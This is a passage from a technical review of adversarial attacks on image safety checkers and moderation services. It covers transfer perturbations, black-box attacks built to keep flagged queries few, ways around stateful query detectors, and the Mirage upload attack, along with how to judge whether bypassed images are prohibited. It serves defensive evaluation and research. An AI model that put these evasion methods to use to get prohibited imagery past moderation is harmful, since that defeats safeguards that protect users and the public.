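| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.3%, 31.5% | 69.6%, 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | 72.4%, 68.3% | 82.2%, 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.3%, 71.3% | 77.6%, 81.2% |

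Replacing the model lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 14 points for two providers and raised it by about 4 points for the third. On both GPT models, changing the attack made a bigger difference than changing the model. A provider that retests its new model only with last year's attack will therefore probably overestimate the improvement.

### Commercial moderation services

Few public tests measure whether current commercial services block altered pictures. Two from 2026 together cover five moderation services, and only one of these tests measures transfer.

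Zhang and colleagues started with ten explicit pictures that two small commercial nudity detectors, NSFW Check and Nyckel, had flagged with average confidence above 98%. They used open CLIP models to move each picture's embedding towards that of each of ten innocuous pictures, within a perturbation budget of 8/255. Both detectors classified all 100 results as neutral, with average confidence of about 91%.

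The researchers then asked three image generators to redraw the same pictures in another style. All three had refused every original. With the perturbation added, Grok's generator accepted 92% of the requests, OpenAI's 94% and Google's 82%. The researchers inspected the redrawn pictures and report that the explicit content remained.

This is the strongest published evidence for the claim that matters here, because it counts only prohibited pictures accepted as safe, and people checked the content. However, all 100 pictures derive from ten originals that the researchers picked by hand, so the sample is less varied than its size implies. The two detectors may also use a CLIP encoder, which would make the result a case of shared encoders.

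The experiment also doesn't isolate the output check. The perturbation was in the uploaded image, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it misled the part of the system that decides whether to proceed, while the generator worked from the image's visible content. If the services also checked the finished pictures, those checks missed explicit content too. The perturbation might have survived the redrawing, or the checks might be weaker on drawn pictures, as Qu and colleagues' painted variants suggest.

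Alecci and colleagues tested three much larger services, OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They used simple changes to the picture that were not computed against any model, so their study did not involve transfer. To compare the services, they took 1,000 pornographic pictures and counted only those that a service flagged before the change and accepted after it.

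| Change to the picture | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most damaging of three fixed colour changes | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| One kind of random noise, similarity at least 0.6 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

The similarity measure is 1 for identical pictures, so 0.6 allows clearly visible damage. Alecci and colleagues relied on this measure instead of human judges. The rates for Amazon and Google also depend on where the researchers drew the line between safe and unsafe, because these services return labels or likelihoods and leave the decision to the customer, while OpenAI's service returns a decision. On a more varied set of sexual, violent and self-harm pictures, the most damaging colour change got 34.7% of the flagged pictures accepted, four times the rate for pornography. Many of those pictures were probably closer to the threshold before the change.

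These figures provide a baseline for any future transfer experiment. If plain noise gets 30% of pictures accepted, a computed perturbation has to get more accepted with the same amount of visible distortion to be an improvement.

No published study seems to have tested transferred perturbations on the large moderation services. OpenAI says that it built omni-moderation on GPT-4o, and perturbations made with open models caused GPT-4o to describe the wrong picture most of the time, so the moderation service could well share the weakness. But further training for moderation may have changed which features the model relies on, and its task is to detect prohibited content rather than describe the whole picture.

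Retests are just as scarce. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) tested the pornography detectors of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba. The same kind of random noise as in the table, applied to a tenth of the pixels, got past the Google, Amazon and Microsoft detectors every time. Noise worked against Google and Amazon in both studies, seven years apart. The studies measured damage to the picture differently, so their success rates don't show whether the detectors improved. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, in February 2026 and say they received no response.

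### How much defenders can reduce transfer

Keeping a classifier private protects it best when its encoder differs from everything an attacker can download. Among the guard models, perturbations computed on one encoder almost never fooled another. But perturbations computed on five open encoders succeeded two times out of three against the closed models that Jia and colleagues tested.

Preprocessing the image also helps defend against these perturbations. Jia and colleagues tested six methods, from ordinary compression to networks that purify the image, on 100 pairs and six closed models.

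| Condition | Best older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| No preprocessing | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Average of all six methods | 49.5% | 68.8% |
| Most effective method | 38.2% | 58.7% |

The new attack kept more of its success under every preprocessing method. Its designers had computed the perturbations under varied brightness and colour, which may have made them less fragile. The hundred pairs were evidently easier than the full thousand, on which the new attack reached 75.0% without preprocessing, so the differences between rows are more informative than the success rates themselves. Each method was fixed, and a provider that varied its preprocessing at random would be harder to prepare for, but these results do not measure how much harder.

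Running several different classifiers can help if they make different mistakes. If one misses 30% of perturbed pictures and another misses 20%, together they miss 6% when their errors are independent, but as many as 20% when they fail on the same pictures. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a service that ran both commercial detectors would have stopped none of the perturbed pictures. The attacker also must not have access to all the classifiers. Croce and colleagues tested a similarity measure that combines three encoders, one of them trained without captions. It recognised 95.6% of explicit pictures before an attack, but 5.4% after an attack computed on all three encoders.

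Zhang and colleagues doubt that lower transfer is enough. If a defence stops 95% of perturbed pictures, an attacker can prepare many variants and try them through a private account. With 20 independent variants, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. That calculation does not account for each blocked variant being a flagged query.

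## Experiments that use only blocked-or-allowed answers

An attacker who relies only on transfer gets no feedback from the checker before submitting the finished perturbation. A more persistent attacker can submit many versions of a picture and use the answers to choose the next version. The answer is usually just a picture or a refusal, and each refusal means the query was flagged.

### How much one answer reveals

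An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. If the checker allows a version of the picture with probability q, the answer is worth on average

H(q) = −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

bits. This is 1 bit when q is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when q is 0.01. Suppose a checker blocks at 0.5 and gives a prohibited picture a score of 0.92. A small change that lowers the score to 0.90 is progress, but the attacker sees the same refusal as before.

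Answers are informative only near the boundary between blocked and allowed pictures. Given one picture that passes and one that doesn't, an attacker can locate the boundary between them to within a thousandth of the distance using ten answers, because each answer halves the remaining interval. Working out which way the boundary slopes takes many more answers, and the attacker needs the slope to find a point on the boundary close to the prohibited picture.

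With white-box access, the gradient gives this direction at once. Without it, the attacker can add random patterns to a picture on the boundary and compare the versions that pass with those that don't. If the boundary is nearly flat in that region, n answers give an estimated direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about

√(2n / πd),

where d is the number of pixel values and n is much smaller than d. For a picture with 150,528 values, 100 answers give a cosine of about 0.02, 1,000 answers about 0.065 and 10,000 answers about 0.2. The true gradient has a cosine of 1. The estimate also goes out of date as soon as the attack moves to another part of the boundary, so the attacker has to repeat the work. Newer attacks reduce d by trying only certain families of patterns.

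*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries to find a small perturbation reliably. Later methods reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

### Refusals cost more than other answers

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that researchers had been counting the wrong thing. Uploading a harmless photograph costs a user almost nothing, whereas a flagged query can lead to a suspended account. They propose measuring an attack by

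cost = Q_total·c₀ + Q_flagged·c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger additional cost of a refusal.

The existing attacks did poorly by this measure. The table gives median queries per picture against an ImageNet object classifier. The researchers treated the picture's correct label as the "blocked" answer and any other label as "allowed". The first four rows are for a Euclidean norm of 10, which is about 6.6 steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly. The last two allow up to 8 steps per value.

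| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump, 8 steps | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS, 8 steps | 328 | 244 |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. Halving an interval leads to a refusal about half the time, and so does trying random patterns at the boundary.

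The new attacks approach the boundary from the allowed side in small steps and stop at the first refusal. If the interval has 1,000 steps, repeatedly halving it takes about ten queries and five refusals, while searching in small steps takes up to 1,000 queries but only one refusal. The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same structure, in which the goal is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

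Depending on the attack, this reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Even the largest reduction, from 4,975 flagged queries to 686 for OPT, still left hundreds. OPT's allowed queries rose about 350-fold, to roughly 1.7 million for one picture.

The factor of 7.3 is also large partly because the original OPT attack was inefficient. Unmodified HopSkipJump needed 953 flagged queries, only 1.4 times as many as the improved OPT. Under the Euclidean norm, HopSkipJump needed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many flagged queries as the best new attack. Debenedetti and colleagues consider their Euclidean attacks probably impractical against a real service.

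Their version of RayS is more of a concern for operators. At a budget of 8 steps, it needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, while the original needed 2.1 to 2.4 times as many. It made only 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total as the original. One of the three classifiers in this test was LAION's detector. To avoid collecting explicit pictures, the researchers used ImageNet photographs that this detector had flagged with high confidence. Some of these may have been false positives.

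They also tested RayS on an unnamed commercial nudity detector with 200 of these photographs. To reach a median change of 32 steps out of 255, the original attack needed 172 flagged queries and the new version needed 79, but total queries rose from 225 to 311. The detector was harder to fool than the open models, probably because it accepted only ordinary image files, whose whole-number pixel values rule out very fine adjustments. A change of 32 steps is noticeable, though the researchers report that it preserved the content.

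The detector did not penalise refusals, so the consequences were estimated from Meta's published rules for Facebook, which restricted an account for a day after seven violations. At seven refusals per account, the original attack would use up 25 accounts per picture and the new attack 12. An image generator's provider could set a much lower limit.

### Any ratio of costs

The 2023 attacks are designed as if the number of allowed queries did not matter. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) shows that one of them sends around a million allowed queries for every 100 flagged ones. On a social network that suspends accounts after ten violations and permits 2,400 posts a day, the 100 refusals would get ten accounts suspended. Sending the million allowed posts would take about 400 accounts in a day, or a single account more than a year.

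Salmani and colleagues let c*, the ratio of a flagged query's cost to an allowed query's, take any value. Their search divides each interval in the ratio 1 to c* instead of in half. This is ordinary halving when the costs are equal, and it becomes the small-step search when a flagged query's cost is infinite. At a ratio of 1,000, ordinary halving cost about 2.5 times as much as their search. To estimate the boundary's slope, they also took more of the samples from the allowed side and gave the rarer flagged samples more weight.

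The second change matters more, because attacks that estimate slopes spend most of their queries on the step it modifies. When a refusal counted as much as 1,000 allowed queries, both changes together roughly halved the perturbation that HopSkipJump needed with a total budget of 250,000, which permits at most 250 refusals. The strongest attack in the test reached a median Euclidean norm of under 6 within that budget, whereas the improved OPT of 2023 needed 686 refusals to reach 10. The gains were generally small when a refusal counted only two or five times as much as an allowed query.

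A few hundred refusals per picture is still a lot for one account. These attacks also had an easier task than fooling a safety checker, because any wrong label out of 1,000 counted as success. The classifiers always gave the same answer to the same picture, whereas a service that generates a new image for each request can vary its answer.

### Recognising a series of related queries

A provider can look for a pattern across queries as well as count refusals. All these attacks submit long series of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed using this pattern to detect the process of making an adversarial example, instead of judging each picture separately.

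The early version compared queries only within one account, so an attacker could avoid detection by using several accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares every query with recent queries from all accounts. It reduces each picture to a small set of hashes, chosen so that similar pictures share many of them. It detected most attacks after two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. When it rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker continued after the first rejection.

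Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, later completed an attack without triggering Blacklight by making small random changes to the pictures, which disturbed their fingerprints. Lowering the similarity needed for a match would catch more of these attempts but also flag more harmless queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on the detection rate from this trade-off.

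Lee and colleagues try to improve the trade-off with a second test. Their system first collects similar queries, then examines how the classifier's scores change over time. The provider can see these scores even if the user can't. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, while the scores of similar harmless pictures should vary without a trend. The researchers hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 unrelated pictures and 2,000 stills from fixed cameras. The table shows averages over five attacks.

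| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: harmless queries flagged | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, retuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills, so its false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic would be lower. At one point the paper defines both rates as shares of the flagged queries, but under that definition they would add up to 100%, and they do not. The table therefore uses the ordinary meaning, which the paper gives elsewhere.

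The new system withstood an adaptive attack that probes the detector before starting, but that test covered only the similarity check. An attacker who also tried to hide the drift in the scores might do better.

Image editing is probably a harder setting than any of these tests. People who edit a photograph often submit it ten times in a row with slightly different instructions, a pattern that closely resembles an attack when a program compares uploads. If the service refuses an edit and the user softens the request, the checker's scores will drift too. None of these studies measured false alarms on an editing service.

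Related-query detection also makes it harder for an attacker to reduce the number of refusals. Debenedetti and colleagues left such detectors out of their measure of attack efficiency, but an attack that replaces five refusals with hundreds of nearly identical allowed queries gives a similarity detector far more related queries to match.

### The same input can get two different answers

With a generator, the checker's answer also depends on the seed. When the service picks a new seed for each request, the same prompt and upload can be refused the first time and produce a picture the second. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), a study of how artists and laypeople use Stable Diffusion, instead used the same four seeds for all participants, so two people who typed the same prompt received the same four pictures.

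The variation largely disappears in averages. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that when about 1% of a model's training data was unsafe, its share of unsafe pictures, measured over 10,000 images, hardly changed with the generation seed. The answer to a single request remains just as unpredictable.

Random seeds are a serious obstacle to an attacker who wants to estimate a boundary. Let a(x) be the probability that the checker allows the result when the user uploads x. The attacker wants to know whether a small change to x has raised a(x), but each query returns only one random outcome. Telling a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.55, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would take about 1,600 queries for each version of x. With a fixed seed and a deterministic program, one query per version shows whether the decision has changed.

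On the other hand, random seeds make it possible to succeed without learning anything. If each attempt independently passes with probability p, at least one of n attempts passes with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Any experiment that allows several queries needs a comparison with repeating the unmodified query the same number of times. Without it, a high success rate may only show that the attacker had many chances.

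### Mirage

*Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this approach on image generators. In its threat model, a malicious user uploads a harmless-looking picture as part of the prompt to make the generator produce a prohibited image that the output checker will allow. The user doesn't have the weights of the generator or the checker, but has an open encoder similar to the one the generator uses to read uploads.

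Mirage first computes a perturbation on the open encoder that moves the upload's embedding towards a chosen target and away from concepts that checkers commonly block. If the checker refuses the result, Mirage makes small random changes to the upload and tries again, up to 20 queries in all. In the main tests, no pixel value changed by more than 8 steps out of 255.

The researchers tested three open generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky 2.2. They combined each with three checkers: Stable Diffusion's built-in one, which is based on CLIP; a trained classifier that uses a vision transformer (ViT), a common type of image network; and NudeNet's body-region detector. All tests took place in the laboratory, and none attacked a commercial service. The targets were 200 explicit or offensive pictures and 100 written descriptions from a set of inappropriate prompts. The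 bypass rates in the table count only the checker's decision, so they include some pictures that passed but did not match their targets.

| Generator and target | CLIP checker | ViT checker | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, picture | 80.0% | 18.5% | 43.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, picture | 100% | 28.0% | 98.0% |
| Kandinsky 2.2, picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, description | 100% | 90.0% | 96.0% |
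| Stable Diffusion XL, description | 100% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Kandinsky 2.2, description | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ViT checker resisted attacks with picture targets much better than the other two checkers on both Stable Diffusion models. On Kandinsky, nearly every attempt passed on the first or second query, so the second stage was almost never needed.

The attacker knew more about the CLIP checker than about the other two. This checker is the one built into Stable Diffusion, and Mirage avoids the concepts that Rando and colleagues recovered from it. The attacker therefore knew exactly which concepts it detects, but not that the service used it. The targets also include violent pictures, which neither this checker nor NudeNet is meant to detect, so some of the bypasses may be due to gaps in coverage.

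A table in *Mirage* incorrectly lists MMA-Diffusion's image attack as unable to bypass an output checker. Yang and colleagues reported that the attack bypassed one with white-box access, as *Mirage* acknowledges in its introduction.

### Which stage does the work

Shi, Zhang and colleagues also ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 tests on versions of Mirage with parts removed. In the first row below, the attack only moves the upload towards the target. In the second, it also moves the upload away from the blocked concepts, and in the third, it adds the queries.

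| Version | Picture targets: CLIP, ViT, NudeNet | Descriptions: CLIP, ViT, NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the target only | 4.5%, 0.5%, 2.0% | 43%, 20%, 14% |
| Also away from blocked concepts | 7.5%, 0.5%, 1.5% | 63%, 40%, 39% |
| With up to 20 queries | 80.0%, 18.5%, 43.5% | 100%, 90%, 96% |

For description targets, moving away from the blocked concepts clearly helped against all three checkers, which is evidence that this part of the attack transfers. For picture targets, it made hardly any difference. Successes out of 200 rose from 9 to 15 against the first checker, stayed at 1 against the second and fell from 4 to 3 against the third. Nearly all of the success with pictures came from the queries.

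Mirage's second stage is much closer to making up to 20 random tries than to estimating the boundary between blocked and allowed pictures. It stops at the first picture the checker allows, so every earlier answer was a refusal, and identical refusals give no information about which random change brought the picture closer to passing. The researchers, however, describe the stage as a refinement that compensates for the remaining mismatch between the open encoder and the unknown checker.

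### Could plain retrying explain the result?

Retrying the same upload would produce new pictures only if the seed changed between queries. The paper does not specify whether it did, and the procedure's listed inputs do not include a seed. If the seed stayed the same and the program was otherwise deterministic, every retry would return the same refusal. The whole increase would then come from the random changes to the upload, and the comparison below would not apply.

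If the seed did change, the second row of the previous table gives the chance p that one attempt passes, and the formula above gives the result of 20 plain repetitions. The last column repeats the calculation with the ends of the 95% Wilson interval for p.

| Checker | Passed on one attempt | Mirage, up to 20 queries | Plain retrying, 20 attempts | Range from the uncertainty in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
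| CLIP | 15 of 200 | 80.0% | 79% | 61–92% |
| ViT | 1 of 200 | 18.5% | 10% | 2–43% |
| NudeNet | 3 of 200 | 43.5% | 26% | 10–59% |

Retrying would do as well as Mirage against the CLIP checker. Mirage did better than the calculation predicts against the other two, but those predictions are based on one initial success for the ViT checker and three for the other. A second success against the ViT checker would have doubled p and raised the prediction from 10% to 18%, almost exactly what Mirage achieved.

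The calculation also assumes that every target has the same chance of passing, which is unlikely. If 15 of the 200 targets always passed and the other 185 never did, the average chance would still be 7.5%, but 20 attempts would get no more pictures through than one. For a given average p, unequal chances can only lower the success rate of retrying, because the function 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ flattens as p rises. The 79%, 10% and 26% are therefore upper limits for those values of p. If better measurements confirmed the values for ViT and NudeNet, the random changes to the upload would have raised the success rate above what new seeds alone could achieve.

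The query counts suggest that Mirage succeeded against CLIP by retrying. If every attempt had a 7.5% chance of success and the limit was 20 attempts, successful series would take 8.0 attempts on average, and Mirage's took 8.1. For ViT and NudeNet, the corresponding calculations give 10.3 and 10.0, but the actual averages were 9.2 and 8.5.

The size of the perturbation also mattered little. When the researchers tripled the budget from 4 steps to 12, the bypass rate for picture targets rose from 72% to 81.5% with the CLIP checker and from 45% to 51% with NudeNet, but fell from 20% to 18% with ViT. An attack that depended on pushing the picture across a boundary should have gained more.

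The same paper reports similar results for a second attack, the hijacking attack by Chen, Dong and Xie, which was not designed to evade a checker. Adding the query stage raised its bypass rates from 4.5%, 0.5% and 2.0% to 54.5%, 4.0% and 23.5%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, plain retrying could reach up to 60%, 10% and 33% in 20 attempts, so the query stage did no better. This comparison supposedly allowed up to 50 queries, although its Mirage figures are identical to those from the test with 20. If the limit was 50, retrying could have reached higher rates.

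None of this shows that Mirage fails, because a user who gets a prohibited picture on the eighth attempt has got past the checker, whether the altered upload or a new seed was responsible. But the best defence depends on the cause. If new seeds account for the success, a more robust encoder would help less than limiting the number of attempts or making the checker more consistent across versions of the same picture, as Park and colleagues tried to do with SC-Pro. Running the same upload with 20 different seeds, and 20 altered uploads with a single seed, would largely settle which cause is responsible.

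### The refusals behind a low query count

Shi, Zhang and colleagues call Mirage query-efficient because its successes took few queries on average. That average leaves out the targets that never passed, each of which presumably used all 20 queries and was refused every time. With those included, picture targets on Stable Diffusion 1.5 took roughly 12 flagged queries per picture that passed with the CLIP checker, 33 with NudeNet and 96 with ViT. The ViT figure is higher than the 79 that Debenedetti and colleagues needed to fool a commercial detector, although the two tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

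Twelve refusals would exceed the limit of seven taken from Facebook's rules. A provider that reacted to the first few refusals would stop most of Mirage's successful series of queries on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with picture targets, but would hardly affect attacks that passed on the first or second query.

Detectors of related queries might not react in time. The system by Lee and colleagues waits for at least 15 similar queries before it examines the scores, and on average it identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Most of Mirage's successful attacks would have finished by then. Blacklight, by Li, Shan and colleagues, detected most attacks after two to six queries. That would be soon enough for many of the longer series of queries, but nobody has tested Blacklight on uploads to an image generator.

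## Measuring whether the image still shows prohibited content

A bypass rate alone proves little, because even a blank image passes every safety checker. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the checker accepts the picture (A) and the picture shows prohibited content (H):

P(A and H) = P(A) · P(H | A).

The attack success rate is the bypass rate, P(A), multiplied by the share of accepted pictures that are prohibited, P(H | A). If 80% of pictures pass and half of those are prohibited, the attack success rate is 40%.

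Two attacks can have the same success rate for different reasons. Suppose one attack makes the generator produce prohibited content in 90% of attempts, and the checker accepts 10% of those images. Another produces prohibited content in 20% of attempts, and the checker accepts 45% of those images. Both attacks succeed in 9% of attempts, but the second gets a much larger share of its prohibited images past the checker. Researchers can detect this difference only if they also check whether the blocked images show prohibited content.

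### One output or the best of several

A study can count one output per request, or count a request as successful if any of several outputs succeeds. These rates measure different things, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows with attacks on language models. One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 attempts per request and the older one had a single attempt. A request that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

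Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times to a version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model, with the randomness of the output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

An attack succeeds only if the same image passes the safety checker and shows prohibited content. If a request produces two explicit images that the checker blocks and two harmless ones that it accepts, the attack has failed. A program that recorded "at least one accepted" and "at least one explicit" separately would count it as a success.

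Scoring each request by the best of several outputs also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 10% of harmless pictures prohibited. If it examines 20 harmless pictures for each request and its errors are independent, it will report at least one false success for about 88% of requests.

### The gap between bypass and success in Mirage

Shi and colleagues reported both rates for the *Mirage* experiments. They counted an attempt as successful if the checker accepted the picture and the picture's CLIP similarity to the attack's target exceeded 0.225 when the target was a written description, or 0.375 when it was another picture. The last row of the table shows SneakyPrompt, a prompt attack they ran for comparison.

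| Test | Checker | Bypass rate | Also met the similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky 2.2, descriptions | CLIP | 100% | 51% |
| Kandinsky 2.2, descriptions | ViT | 100% | 63% |
| Kandinsky 2.2, descriptions | NudeNet | 100% | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, descriptions | NudeNet | 98% | 75% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, pictures | CLIP | 80% | 79.5% |
| SneakyPrompt, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 85% | 39% |

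The attack on Kandinsky had perfect bypass rates, but by the study's own test, about half of the pictures that passed the CLIP checker did not follow their targets. The 51% figure is based on 100 descriptions, and its 95% interval runs from 41% to 61%.

The difference between 51% and 63% probably has little to do with the checkers. Both accepted nearly every Kandinsky picture on the first query, so they barely affected which pictures were compared with the targets. New starting noise could explain a difference of this size.

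### What CLIP similarity measures

Similarity to a target doesn't measure whether a picture shows prohibited content. Suppose the target describes a bloody fight in a crowded bar. A picture of a crowded bar without blood may exceed the similarity threshold because it matches the setting, and a violent picture set in a forest may fall below it even though a checker should block it. The 51% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of prohibited pictures.

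*CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the measure to grade captions. In a test on pairs of captions, one correct and one that mentioned a wrong object, the measure gave the correct caption the higher score 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its errors matter here because one object can be enough to make a picture prohibited.

CLIP similarity can also stay high when a picture is visibly distorted, as *DUAW* (2023) found. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), the average CLIP score rose slightly over five rounds of editing while people's ratings of the pictures fell by 44%, and the correlation between the two was only 0.42. The ratings concerned quality, so they show how much CLIP can overlook but not how badly it would judge safety.

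Another problem with Mirage is that it computes its perturbations with CLIP encoders and is then evaluated in the same kind of embedding space. The test is not completely circular, because Shi and colleagues score the generated picture rather than the upload. But the generator also encodes the upload with CLIP, and the attack may favour pictures that are close to the target in CLIP's embedding space but do not look like it to a person. CLIP similarity and human judgement can differ widely, as Croce and colleagues' noise-like images showed.

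Shi and colleagues also took the thresholds from the attack's own results, using the lowest similarities they observed among successful generations without a checker. Thresholds based on human judgements of separate pictures would have been more informative.

### Classifiers and multimodal models as judges

The safety checker under attack can't be used to measure whether the images that pass it still show prohibited content. It has already accepted those images, so the attack's measured success rate would always be zero. A different classifier can find some of the content that the checker missed, but its own error rate may be high.

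*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers before choosing one as its judge. Two people labelled 400 generated images and settled disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker agreed with these labels 59.0% of the time, MultiHeaded 73.5% and a moderation API 89.2%. The built-in checker would have been a poor judge for that study, though its low score probably reflects its narrow coverage as much as its accuracy, since it covers only sexual content.

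*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports five kinds of judgement of the same pictures. The researchers generated the pictures from MMA-Diffusion's altered prompts to test a new method of steering generation away from prohibited content. They combined this method with two existing defences, SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) and SAFREE, and compared it with an older method, SGF. Five doctoral students labelled 1,000 pictures for each combination without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the share of pictures judged unsafe.

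| Judge | SLD, older method | SLD, new method | SAFREE, older method | SAFREE, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| Q16 | 31.2% | 18.1% | 43.7% | 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2% | 12.1% | 48.7% | 6.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 43.1% | 12.8% | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| People | 44.1% | 15.3% | 47.9% | 13.1% |

All five judges correctly ranked the new method above the older one, but they differed widely on the size of the improvement. With SLD, people found a drop of 28.8 points and NudeNet only 12.8, because NudeNet missed much of the prohibited content under the older method and slightly overcounted it under the new one. A judge's accuracy could also change sharply between conditions. The two multimodal guard models' results were closer to people's with SLD, but with SAFREE the models found only about half of the prohibited content that remained under the new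 method.

High agreement on rankings can hide this kind of error. *UniSAFE* (2026) combined three multimodal judges and compared their risk ratings with those of independent human raters. The correlation was 0.962, and the judges ranked every model and task in the same order as the human raters did. A judge that rated every system somewhat too low would also rank them correctly, so the correlation does not show that an individual success rate is accurate.

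An automated judge's accuracy also depends on what it is shown. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), the judge agreed with human labels on about 92% of pictures generated from unsafe prompts, but on 79.91% of edited pictures that it judged without the user's request. The researchers attribute the difference to ambiguity, since an innocent-looking edit may be harmful only in light of the request. A study of an output checker that receives only the picture should use a judge that also receives only the picture, or separately report judgements made with and without the request.

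*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, agreed with the majority of three experts on 84.2% of 120 cases and tended to flag ambiguous pictures as unsafe. The researchers call this tendency desirable for safety evaluation, but in a study of attacks it would inflate the success rate, because harmless pictures flagged as prohibited would count as successful attacks.

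### How far people agree

Human raters are the best reference for what a picture shows, but their agreement can be modest. The 0.47 that Qu and colleagues reported for their annotators is a Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the observed share of agreeing pairs of labels, and P_e is the share that would agree if raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Agreement was slightly higher for real pictures (0.49) than for generated ones (0.46).

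In the final labels, 47% of the images were safe, 31% unsafe and 22% unclassifiable, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is about 0.47² + 0.31² + 0.22² ≈ 0.37. A kappa of 0.47 then means that two raters gave the same label about 66% of the time. This figure is approximate because the third rater labelled only the images on which the first two disagreed.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose two raters each call 5% of pictures prohibited but never choose the same ones. They agree on 90% of the pictures, yet kappa is about −0.05. If each called half of the pictures prohibited, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. Readers therefore cannot directly compare kappas from studies with different shares of prohibited pictures.

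Disagreement between raters can double an attack's measured success rate. Suppose two raters agree that a third of the accepted pictures are prohibited and another third are permitted, but disagree on the rest. The share of prohibited pictures is 33% if both raters have to agree and 67% if one is enough. If a study reports only one of these figures, readers can't see how much the result depends on the rule for combining ratings, which may affect the success rate more than the attack does.

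Ratings also depend on who the raters are. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a picture generated for the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory". Fourteen of 25 raters considered it moderately harmful, and the higher scores came from women. A panel of three drawn at random from these 25 would have a majority for "harmful" about 59% of the time. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked raters how harmful a picture was to them and how harmful it would be to others, and broke down the answers by gender, age and ethnicity. Such questions are useful for writing a policy, but to measure an attack, raters should decide whether a picture breaks an existing one.

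### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, researchers can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of prohibited pictures that the judge calls prohibited, and specificity is the share of permitted pictures that it calls permitted. If the true share of prohibited pictures is θ, the judge will on average report

p = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

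θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge has a specificity of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.8, a measured rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, so about 43% of the pictures lost their prohibited content. If the perturbation also lowers the judge's sensitivity to 0.5, the same measured rate corresponds to a true rate of 0.4/0.4, or 100%, so none of the pictures lost it.

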